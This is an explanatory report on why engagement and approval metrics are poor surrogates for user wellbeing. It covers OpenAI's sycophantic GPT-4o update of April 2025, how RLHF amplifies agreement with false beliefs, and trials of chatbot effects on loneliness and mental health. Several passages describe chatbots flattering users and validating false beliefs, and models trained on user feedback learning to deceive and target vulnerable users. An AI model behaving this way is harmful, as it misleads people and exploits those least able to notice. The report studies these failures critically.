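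A surrogate that tracks survival in individual patients is still not validated if it fails to predict survival benefits across trials. *Surrogate endpoints in advanced sarcoma trials* looked at cancers of the soft tissues and found that patients whose disease took longer to progress also tended to live longer, but the evidence across trials was too weak to validate time to progression as a surrogate. A low trial-level R² does not prove that a surrogate is worthless, because it may partly reflect noise in small trials or later treatments that even out survival between the groups. But nobody can safely use such a surrogate to predict whether the next drug will save lives.

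### What this would take for an AI metric

For a deployment metric, each product change that a company tests against the old version counts as one trial. To validate daily return as a surrogate for wellbeing, the company would need to measure the effects of many changes on daily return, and the effects of those same changes on wellbeing months later. A single A/B test, however large, gives one point on the graph. The colon cancer researchers had 25 points, and their predictions for new trials were still rough.

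The changes also have to be comparable. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* (Belin, Tan and colleagues, 2020) holds that researchers must validate that surrogate separately for each disease and each treatment. Fifty changes to a chatbot's menus would therefore reveal little about a change to its tone. The company should also include changes it tested and rejected. Nearly all the changes it released improved the metric, so if it follows up only those, it will learn little about what happens when the metric falls.

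Few of the necessary measurements will exist unless someone plans for them. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, advise medical researchers to record the true outcome even in trials too small to give a clear answer on it, because later validation studies can pool the results. A company could do the same by surveying a random sample of users from both groups in each A/B test six months later. But if it ends the test after two weeks and gives everyone the winning version, it will have no control group left to survey.

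## Approval ratings and daily return: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default language model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Users had preferred the update in an A/B test, but OpenAI began to withdraw it four days after release because the chatbot had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it should have corrected them.

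We know a good deal about how OpenAI made this decision because it published two accounts within days, and New York Times reporters later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

### How OpenAI trained and tested the update

To update a model's behaviour, OpenAI first trains it to imitate a broad set of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The developers choose the weight of each signal.

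For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave an early assessment that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), staff who later examined what went into the update concluded that training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

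Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these on a small share of users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily when they used it.

| Check before release | What it covered | Result for HH |
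|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat and personality, using prepared test questions | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide | Among the best versions |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Best of the versions tested |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model came across in conversation | Slightly off, according to some testers |
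| Sycophancy evaluation | Whether the model agrees when it shouldn't | OpenAI did not run one |

The two accounts differ on how clearly staff warned the company. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going, and opened a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts agree that the company chose to rely on its good metrics despite the unease of some experts.

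### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Users complained right away about unearned praise. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

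The restored version, known internally as GG, dated from late March. Its notes in *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025) describe it as "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative" and do not mention flattery. But after the April release, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because that would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. It did not release a less flattering default model until August.

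Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. Without a comparison group, one cannot tell from these cases how many of the crises would have happened anyway, or how many involved a particular version. The cases are still a reason to treat the episode as more serious than four days of irritating flattery.

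### What the metrics stood for

OpenAI used ratings and daily return as surrogates for how much ChatGPT helped people. A spokesperson told reporters that the company watches whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Return is often a sign of usefulness, since people abandon tools that don't work, but people also return to a chatbot because it flatters them, and neither metric distinguishes the two reasons.

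The metrics were misleading from the start, like the heart recordings in CAST. A longer A/B test with the same metrics might only have confirmed that users liked HH. OpenAI lacked a direct measure of sycophancy, and it would not have had to wait months for one. Testers can present a model with false claims and bad plans and count how often it agrees with them. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

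A sycophancy evaluation is still a surrogate. It measures whether a model gives in too easily, but not whether its users make worse decisions or become lonelier over the following months. Measuring those outcomes requires following the users, as researchers have since done in month-long trials.

The public complaints were also only a surrogate for the true outcome. Neither account explains why users in the A/B test liked a version that people online hated. The people who complained were ChatGPT's most vocal users, whose tastes may have differed from other users' tastes. Flattery may also please people in a single comparison but annoy them by the end of a weekend. The average user may even have kept liking HH. OpenAI was still right to withdraw it, because praise can harm a person with a bad business plan even if they enjoy it.

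### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In a longer account on May 2, it promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to block a release over problems such as deception or personality even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

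These are sensible remedies for the failure in April, especially the willingness to let a qualitative warning stop a release. The promise about long-term satisfaction is vaguer, because OpenAI doesn't explain in either statement how it would measure that satisfaction or how long it would wait.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and challenged delusional thinking. In October psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Some users found the new model cold. OpenAI then let people choose a friendlier personality, and the same month it set its staff a target of increasing daily users.

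GPT-4o itself proved hard to remove. OpenAI withdrew it when GPT-5 came out, but restored it for paying customers within days after users protested. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, though *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* notes that developers could still use it. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models now offered the warmth people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not cite sycophancy as a reason. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, that 0.1% could be about 100,000 people. The percentage understates the model's appeal if it includes people on the free version, who could not choose it.

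These protests are a problem for the plan to rely on long-term satisfaction. The protesters had used GPT-4o for months and were very satisfied with it. Some may have been right that it was good for them. Others may have been attached to a chatbot that was making their lives worse, and a satisfaction survey would count both groups as successes.

OpenAI has continued to adjust ChatGPT to suit users' preferences. In January 2026 it shortened the default thinking time of one model because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. This is less worrying than flattery, but user preference may again be a poor guide to quality, since users notice a delay more easily than a slightly worse answer. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena in June 2026, demanding records on sycophancy and user retention, among other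 subjects.

### Goodhart's law

A surrogate that works well when a company only measures it can stop working when the company optimizes for it. If OpenAI had only recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better answers would probably have earned better ratings, and a sudden drop would have been a useful warning. But when training rewards high ratings, the model learns habits that raise them, including habits that don't help the user.

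This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen, some of which require no training.

Merely choosing the version with the best score is enough to weaken a metric. Think of a version's rating as the sum of two parts:

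rating = how much it helps users + everything else that affects ratings

The version with the highest rating is likely to be high on both helpfulness and flattery. If the two contributions to ratings are independent and normally distributed with equal variance across versions, then on average only half of the winner's lead in ratings comes from being more helpful. A larger A/B test doesn't fix this, because flattery really does raise ratings.

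The relationship can also change at the extremes. Among ordinary chatbots, warmer ones may be more helpful, because people explain their problems more fully to a friendly one. A company that had confirmed this would still not know whether it held for a chatbot far warmer than any it had studied.

OpenAI used approval both to train HH and to decide whether to release it, which made the A/B test a poor check on the training. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will do well on a test that counts them, even if its answers have become worse in other ways. A company that trains on ratings should therefore evaluate the model with a measure it did not train on.

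### How ratings can make a model sycophantic

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out mathematically when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases sycophancy. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Training then pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

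Take a question in which the user reveals a false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it doesn't, let r be the answer's reward, and let β be the strength of the optimisation. When β is small:

change in the rate of agreement ≈ β × covariance of A and r

The covariance is taken over the answers the original model might give to that question. If answers that agree with the false belief earn higher rewards on average than the others, the covariance is positive and training makes the model more sycophantic, even if the reward model also rewards accuracy. If p is the original rate of agreement, the covariance equals p × (1 − p) × the average difference in reward. When the original model almost never agrees with the false belief, p is close to zero and training has little sycophancy to amplify.

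With stronger optimisation, ideal training would multiply each answer's probability by e^(βr) and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. For example, suppose a model originally agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting one.

| Strength of optimisation (β) | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 30% |
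| 0.1 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 41% |
| 1 | 54% |
| 2 | 76% |

The raters' bias is the same in every row, and only the strength of the training varies. A bias that does little damage in a lightly trained model can therefore do a lot in a heavily trained one.

Shapira and colleagues also show that weak optimisation can reduce sycophancy even when stronger optimisation would increase it. This can happen when corrections earn more on average but a few agreeing answers get extremely high rewards, because strong optimisation favours those few answers. In their experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and this changed the model's behaviour in every set-up they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level.

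All this depends on whether people prefer to be agreed with. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) found that the preference is fairly weak. They used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three collections of human judgments. In one, crowdworkers comparing answers for Anthropic chose the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare chatbots, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected judgments from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right, and agreeing was therefore correct.

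These averages hide a large difference on the questions where sycophancy matters. When users made invalid claims about morals or their relationships with other people, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to a thumbs-up button, because real users judge answers to their own questions. The weak average is therefore not much reassurance for developers whose own ratings come from people who have just asked whether they were right in a personal conflict.

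Ratings are not the only source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text already shifted towards a wrong answer when the prompt contained a claim in its favour, and shifted further if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. At that stage, they rarely abandoned a correct answer because the user objected, but this behaviour appeared in every model with further training, including those that had only imitated example answers and had not yet trained on preferences. Removing the thumbs signal would therefore not have eliminated GPT-4o's sycophancy, though OpenAI's account suggests it would have reduced it.

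OpenAI observed that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse. Consistent with this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

Training on ratings may also harm a minority of users without the harm showing up in an average. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get good feedback. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Simulated users are easier to exploit consistently than real ones, and nothing in the accounts of HH suggests that it singled people out. But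 an A/B test that reports one average for all users could easily miss such targeting.

### Whether repeated A/B tests select for retention

A company could stop training on ratings and still end up with a chatbot optimized to keep people talking. Suppose it tests every change on a sample of users and releases only those that increase retention, the share of users who keep coming back. Some of these changes will make the chatbot more useful, but others will make it flatter people, end every answer with a question, hide its uncertainty so that users don't try a competitor, or encourage them to treat it as a friend. The company keeps both kinds, so over many tests the chatbot gets better at retaining users through methods nobody intended.

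The process resembles evolution, in which selection acts on random mutations. It also resembles a crude form of reinforcement learning in which a change gets a reward of 1 if retention rises and 0 otherwise.

The person who made this argument after the GPT-4o episode also conceded that each A/B test exerts very little selection. A decision to keep or drop a change conveys at most one bit of information, and choosing the best of five versions conveys a little over two. Training on ratings, by contrast, can use millions of judgments to shape how the model writes. The same person therefore did not think that A/B tests had played a major role in shaping chatbots so far, but expected them to matter more as companies tested more changes. OpenAI bought Statsig, a company that makes A/B testing software, in September 2025.

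The evidence so far does not show a steady drift towards flattery. GPT-5 validated users less than the model it replaced, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. Developers who measure a bad habit can train against it faster than A/B tests select for it. The argument for drift is more convincing for habits that nobody measures. HH also shows that a single test can do damage by favouring a flattering candidate that training has already produced.

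### How users rated potentially harmful conversations with Claude

HH was one update, and OpenAI did not publish the ratings behind it. A study of Claude, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), gives a broader picture of what users approve of. The researchers looked for conversations that might leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to judge or act in ways that did not reflect their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential". For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that the government is following them, declare a user's partner abusive after hearing only the user's side, or write every message in a courtship for the user to send.

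The researchers had Claude classify about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, and did not read the conversations themselves. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the conversation could seriously distort the user's beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Milder cases were more common, especially in conversations about relationships. Claude usually distorted beliefs by validating what the user already thought, and it rarely invented falsehoods of its own.

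The approval findings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. This held for beliefs, value judgments and actions.

The researchers then looked at conversations in which the harm seemed to have already happened. Some users had sent a message Claude wrote, then told Claude they regretted it immediately or that "it wasn't me". Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values or adopted judgments that were not their own. But users who had come to believe something false, and in some cases had acted on it, rated their conversations above average. They mostly went on believing it, so they had no reason to complain.

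We would expect this pattern if approval in the moment is a poor guide to how people feel once they know the consequences, but the study does not prove that it is. The low ratings partly result from the method, because the classifier often identified harm from expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to click thumbs-up. The people who regretted their actions also may not have been the ones who had earlier approved of the advice. To show that approval turns into regret, researchers would need ratings from the same people before and after they learn the consequences.

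The study also does not show that the risky behaviour caused the high ratings. Users chose whether to rate, and they may be most likely to do so when a conversation is unusually good or bad. Someone who asks Claude for reassurance about a breakup may also rate more generously than someone whose code won't run, although the same pattern appeared within each subject area. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so we cannot tell how the user would have rated a more cautious reply to the same message. A randomised comparison of the two replies could answer that.

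Biased ratings do not always lead to biased training. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude. Claude wrote 32 replies to each prompt. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest did not make disempowering ones much more or less common. Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, which seems to have removed most of the bias in the raw ratings. But this training had not taught it to prefer replies that left the decision to the user.

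## Chatbots and loneliness: mood after a chat against wellbeing after months

People who tell a chatbot about their troubles often feel better by the end of the conversation, and a company can measure this within minutes by asking them. The true outcome is whether they are less lonely or depressed after months of such conversations. Several research teams have followed users for two weeks to a year to find out.

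### Warmth in measured doses

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed of these experiments. The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned how warm each person's chatbot was, whether the person talked about their emotional life or debated government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

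The researchers varied the warmth by altering the model's internal workings. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in a series of layers. The researchers took thousands of pairs of answers to the same message, one that sought a relationship with the user and one that kept its distance. From these they trained a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that makes the warmer answer more likely when added to the activations at one middle layer. If v is the vector, the model continues from that layer with:

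activations + λ × v

The multiplier λ is the dose. Setting λ to 1 adds one copy of the vector, which makes the chatbot joke, express emotions, talk about "its life" and take an interest in the user. Setting it to −1 subtracts one copy, which makes the chatbot formal and impersonal. At 0 the model behaves as usual. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

A written instruction to be warm would have been simpler than steering, but users can undo it by asking the chatbot to behave differently. In simulations of such requests, models with only written instructions moved about four points on a ten-point warmth scale, while steered models moved less than a quarter of a point. A separate group of 297 people confirmed that the chatbot seemed steadily warmer as the dose rose and that its answers stayed coherent.

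Steering also raised the model's score on a sycophancy test, from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, so the trial measured the effects of warmth and sycophancy together. The model, Llama 3.1 70B, was much smaller than the leading chatbots. But the doses were realistic. When the researchers graded 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the typical 2025 model was about as warm as Llama at a dose of 0.28.

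### What changed over the month

After every conversation, participants rated how engaging the chatbot was from 0 to 100. Warm models (those with positive doses) scored 11 points higher than cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. Ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19 points a session, while those of the warm models fell by 0.17.

Mood followed a similar pattern. People who discussed emotional topics reported their mood just before and after each conversation. Over the month, warm models improved it by 2.5 points more than cold ones, but the improvement from warm models shrank as the sessions went on.

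Participants grew more attached to the chatbot over the month. Each Friday, they rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over, a measure called separation distress. It was 6 points higher with warm models. It also rose by about 2 points a week across all the groups, and somewhat faster with warmer models. Most of the rise came in the final week, so it may partly be a reaction to losing the chatbot when the study ended. Over the same month, participants felt less and less understood by the chatbot.

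None of this showed up in participants' mental health. They completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and general wellbeing before and after the month, and the researchers combined the answers into two scores. Emotional health differed between warm and cold models by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another. Social health, which covers loneliness and contact with other people, differed by 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10).

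These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but a very small average effect of warmth within a month. Dropout is unlikely to have hidden a larger effect, because 91% of those who began the conversations finished and no group lost noticeably more people than another. Warm chatbots did no more for people than cold ones, but everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the result does not show whether talking to one is better than not talking to one.

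### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "liking", the pleasure of an experience, from "wanting", the drive to repeat it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel a growing urge to play while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues suspected that warm chatbots could have a mild version of this effect. They measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the chatbot, and wanting by separation distress.

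They then sorted participants by whether each measure rose or fell over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45% | 14% |
| Liking fell | 23% | 18% |

The researchers see signs of dependency in the 23% of people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. Warm models led to about one extra case for every 23 users compared with cold models. People who discussed emotional topics with a warm model had one extra case for every 11, compared with people who debated policy with a cold one.

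"Dependency" is a strong word for this, because the sorting counts even a slight rise or fall, and being sad that a conversation is over is much milder than craving another. A test of behaviour gave a mixed result. At the end of the study, participants could leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. Those with warm models were not significantly more likely to do so than those with cold ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model.

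The evidence that warm models increase demand is better. After a month of using a warm model, people rated themselves 6 points more likely to seek companionship from AI in future than people who had used a cold one. In a second trial, 1,506 people from the same pool had only one conversation and answered the same question a month later. Warmth made no significant difference there, which suggests that the extra demand comes from repeated use.

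### What a rating after one session would have missed

Suppose a company had compared the warm and cold models by asking users to rate a single conversation, as developers commonly do when collecting preferences for training. It would have been right that people find the warm models more engaging, which was still true after twenty sessions, but it would have overestimated the advantage almost threefold. If it had also taken the ratings as a sign that warmth was good for people, it would have expected a benefit that did not appear in the questionnaire results.

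Participants also rated the chatbot's helpfulness, and warm and cold models scored equally throughout the month. First-session helpfulness ratings would therefore have given a company no reason to prefer the warm models. One trial cannot validate helpfulness as a surrogate for emotional health, but it suggests that a chatbot's warmth affects the answers to some quick questions less than others.

Early ratings were more misleading about the effects of conversation topic. In the first session, people rated emotional conversations 2.6 points more engaging than policy debates, but the gap shrank at a rate that would close it after about twelve sessions. By the end of the month, the people who had discussed their emotions had worse emotional health than those who had debated policy, though the difference was tiny, at 0.06 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.11).

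People who had emotional conversations with a chatbot for a month ended up about as well off as people who had talked to a chatbot once, while those who had debated policy ended up slightly better off. This suggests that the emotional conversations neither helped nor harmed people. The comparison is weaker than the others, however, because people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other.

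Engagement, attachment and the desire for future companionship all peaked at a dose of 0.5. Engagement was lower at 1, where people may have found the chatbot's displays of emotion excessive. A company that kept adding warmth in small steps for as long as ratings rose would end up near the dose that attaches people most, even if it didn't intend to make anyone dependent. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update created pressure in the same direction.

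### Heavy users and lonely users

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran another trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. The groups combined three kinds of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked).

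The trial's best-known result is a correlation that does not come from this random assignment. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people, and scored higher for emotional dependence on the chatbot and for compulsive use. But participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot. The researchers adjusted for initial loneliness, but confounding remains possible. For example, someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more. Fang warned against treating the correlation as proof that more use does harm, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*.

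On average, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell very slightly over the month. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. Differences between the randomly assigned groups were small. People assigned either voice ended slightly less lonely than people who typed, after adjustment for time spent talking. That adjustment weakens the comparison because the voices made people talk for longer, with 6.2 minutes a day for the expressive voice and 4.4 for text.

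Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the study required, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Neither this trial nor the one by Kirk and colleagues can therefore provide much evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. Loneliness, social health and relationships did not differ significantly between the groups. This is useful evidence against a large effect in either direction, but a trial of this size could easily miss a small one.

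### Taking the chatbot away

Trials that give people a chatbot are becoming harder to run because so many people already use one. Researchers also learn little from them about habits that took a year to form. They can instead run a deactivation experiment, paying a random group of existing users to stop temporarily and comparing them with users who continue. Unlike an A/B test, this measures the effect of having the product at all. Researchers developed the method to study social media, and Meta has run its own study there.

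In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an experiment on 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and a control group of 319 to give them up for one day. Everyone had agreed to abstain for payment, and having the control group abstain for a day gave participants less reason to guess what the researchers hoped to find or to quit in disappointment. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

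Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the control group. This effect is small, and would make the average person who gave up AI less lonely than about 54% of the control group, instead of 50%. Participants also reported more social support and saw other people in person more often. They did not spend more or less time working. Their mood and wider psychological wellbeing did not change significantly.

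For 84% of these people, the most frequent use of ChatGPT was productivity rather than company. Some described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues when they would normally have asked a chatbot. If small exchanges like these keep people connected, ratings of the chatbot's answers won't show what is lost when a chatbot replaces those exchanges. A user who gets a good recipe from ChatGPT gives it a thumbs-up, and the rating doesn't record that the user would otherwise have phoned a relative.

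The experiment supports this explanation but does not establish it. Participants were randomly assigned to abstain, so abstaining probably caused both the extra socialising and the drop in loneliness. But the claim that socialising reduced loneliness rests on correlation, because the experiment did not randomise how much people socialised. The finding that abstaining helped most among people who had held a ChatGPT account longest is also correlational, since they may differ from newer users in other ways.

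The effect may also be smaller than it appears. The researchers had planned the study to detect effects three times as large, and a result that only just reaches significance is more likely than most to be an overestimate. Of those who gave up AI for two weeks, 86% completed the final survey of that period, compared with 74% of the control group. If the controls who dropped out were less lonely than those who stayed, that alone could produce a difference. Adjusting for dropout gave similar estimates, though that does not rule the problem out. Participants also knew which group they were in, and those who gave up chatbots may have expected to feel more sociable.

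Other problems would make the estimate too small. In the fourteen-day group, 19% of those who finished had used AI when they weren't supposed to. The study also excluded people who were unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, and they may be the most attached to it.

The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the experiment, at 0.16 standard deviations, though only about 440 people answered that survey. By then, the people who had abstained also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, which was not the case when the abstention ended. These may be delayed benefits that a two-week evaluation would have missed. But two weeks is a short time to go without a product people have used for a year. The novelty of abstaining might wear off, or people might need months to rebuild the habit of asking one another for help.

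### A year later

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed people for much longer but did not run an experiment. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about twelve months later. Those who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

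The associations are small. The researchers estimate that when intensity of use is one standard deviation higher, wellbeing is about 0.02 standard deviations lower through reduced contact with people. Once they accounted for earlier wellbeing and later use, they found no significant direct association between use at the start of the year and wellbeing at the end.

Although the surveys were a year apart, they don't show which came first in the most important link, the one between chatbot use and time with other people. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside that survey's measures of chatbot use and wellbeing. The results therefore fit equally well with chatbots displacing friends and with people turning to chatbots after losing touch with friends.

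Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. Heavy users were less likely to come back, and so were people with higher wellbeing. The study may therefore have lost many heavy users who were happy. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction for this but acknowledge that it cannot remove every bias.

Norell and colleagues tested Rosie, a chatbot for new and expectant mothers, in a randomized trial with a year of follow-up, published in *JAMA Network Open*. Gallagher (2026) summarizes the results in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*. The trial enrolled 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half received access to Rosie, and half joined a book club that sent them a children's book each month.

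After a year, the two groups had almost the same levels of anxiety and depression. The Rosie group scored 0.10 points higher on a 21-point anxiety scale (confidence interval −0.77 to 0.96) and 0.23 points lower on a 27-point depression scale (−1.05 to 0.59). Emergency visits, postnatal check-ups, contraception and sleep did not differ significantly either. Women who were pregnant when they joined reported 40% more complications if they had Rosie (2% to 92%), but other analyses of the same data did not confirm the difference. The researchers suggest that Rosie may have made women more aware of symptoms, or that the result is due to chance. With this many outcomes, one significant difference by chance would not be surprising.

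The intervals make it unlikely that average anxiety or depression changed by much more than a point in either direction. But the trial was a poor test of whether Rosie can treat depression, because most participants had few symptoms to begin with. The typical starting depression score was 3, which left little room to improve. The book club's monthly parcels and optional contact with staff may also have helped the control group.

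The Rosie trial also shows that usage data can mislead. Access to Rosie made no detectable difference to mothers' average anxiety, but within the chatbot group, those who used it more had anxiety scores 1.6 points higher than those who used it less. The most likely explanation is that anxious mothers asked more questions, though an analyst with only the usage records might have concluded that Rosie made mothers anxious. Some of the link between heavy use and loneliness in the OpenAI and MIT trial may likewise exist because lonelier people used the chatbot more.

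### Which claims rest on chance assignment

| Study | What chance decided | What rests on correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm or cold chatbot; emotional topics or policy debates; memory or none | Whether a month of chats is better or worse than one chat |
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice; type of conversation | Heavier use goes with more loneliness |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | People who see Replika as more humanlike report larger effects on their relationships |
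| Zhao and colleagues | Fourteen days without AI or one | Extra socialising explains the drop in loneliness |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing | Continued heavy use goes with less human contact and lower wellbeing |
| Rosie trial, from Gallagher | Chatbot or book club | Heavier use goes with more anxiety |

Most of the alarming claims are in the right-hand column. The main exceptions are the growth in attachment to warm chatbots and the small drop in loneliness among people who gave up AI. The trials do not show that heavy use is safe, because nobody has randomly assigned people to talk to a companion for three hours a day, which would be hard to do ethically. An average near zero could also hide serious harm to a few people, and people in crisis are unlikely to sign up for a month of surveys.

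### Chatbots that treat symptoms

The evidence is more favourable for chatbots that deliver therapy to people who need it. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues tested Therabot in 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half used it for four weeks and half went on a waiting list. At four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. At eight weeks, the falls were 7.9 and 4.2 points, so the advantage lasted for at least a month after the treatment period.

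A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, since people on it get no attention and know they are missing out. Face-to-face group therapy is a harder one, but ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports a trial in which distressed university students had less anxiety after twelve weeks with a chatbot than after group therapy. The investigators still considered the chatbot best suited to early help or to use alongside other care, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*.

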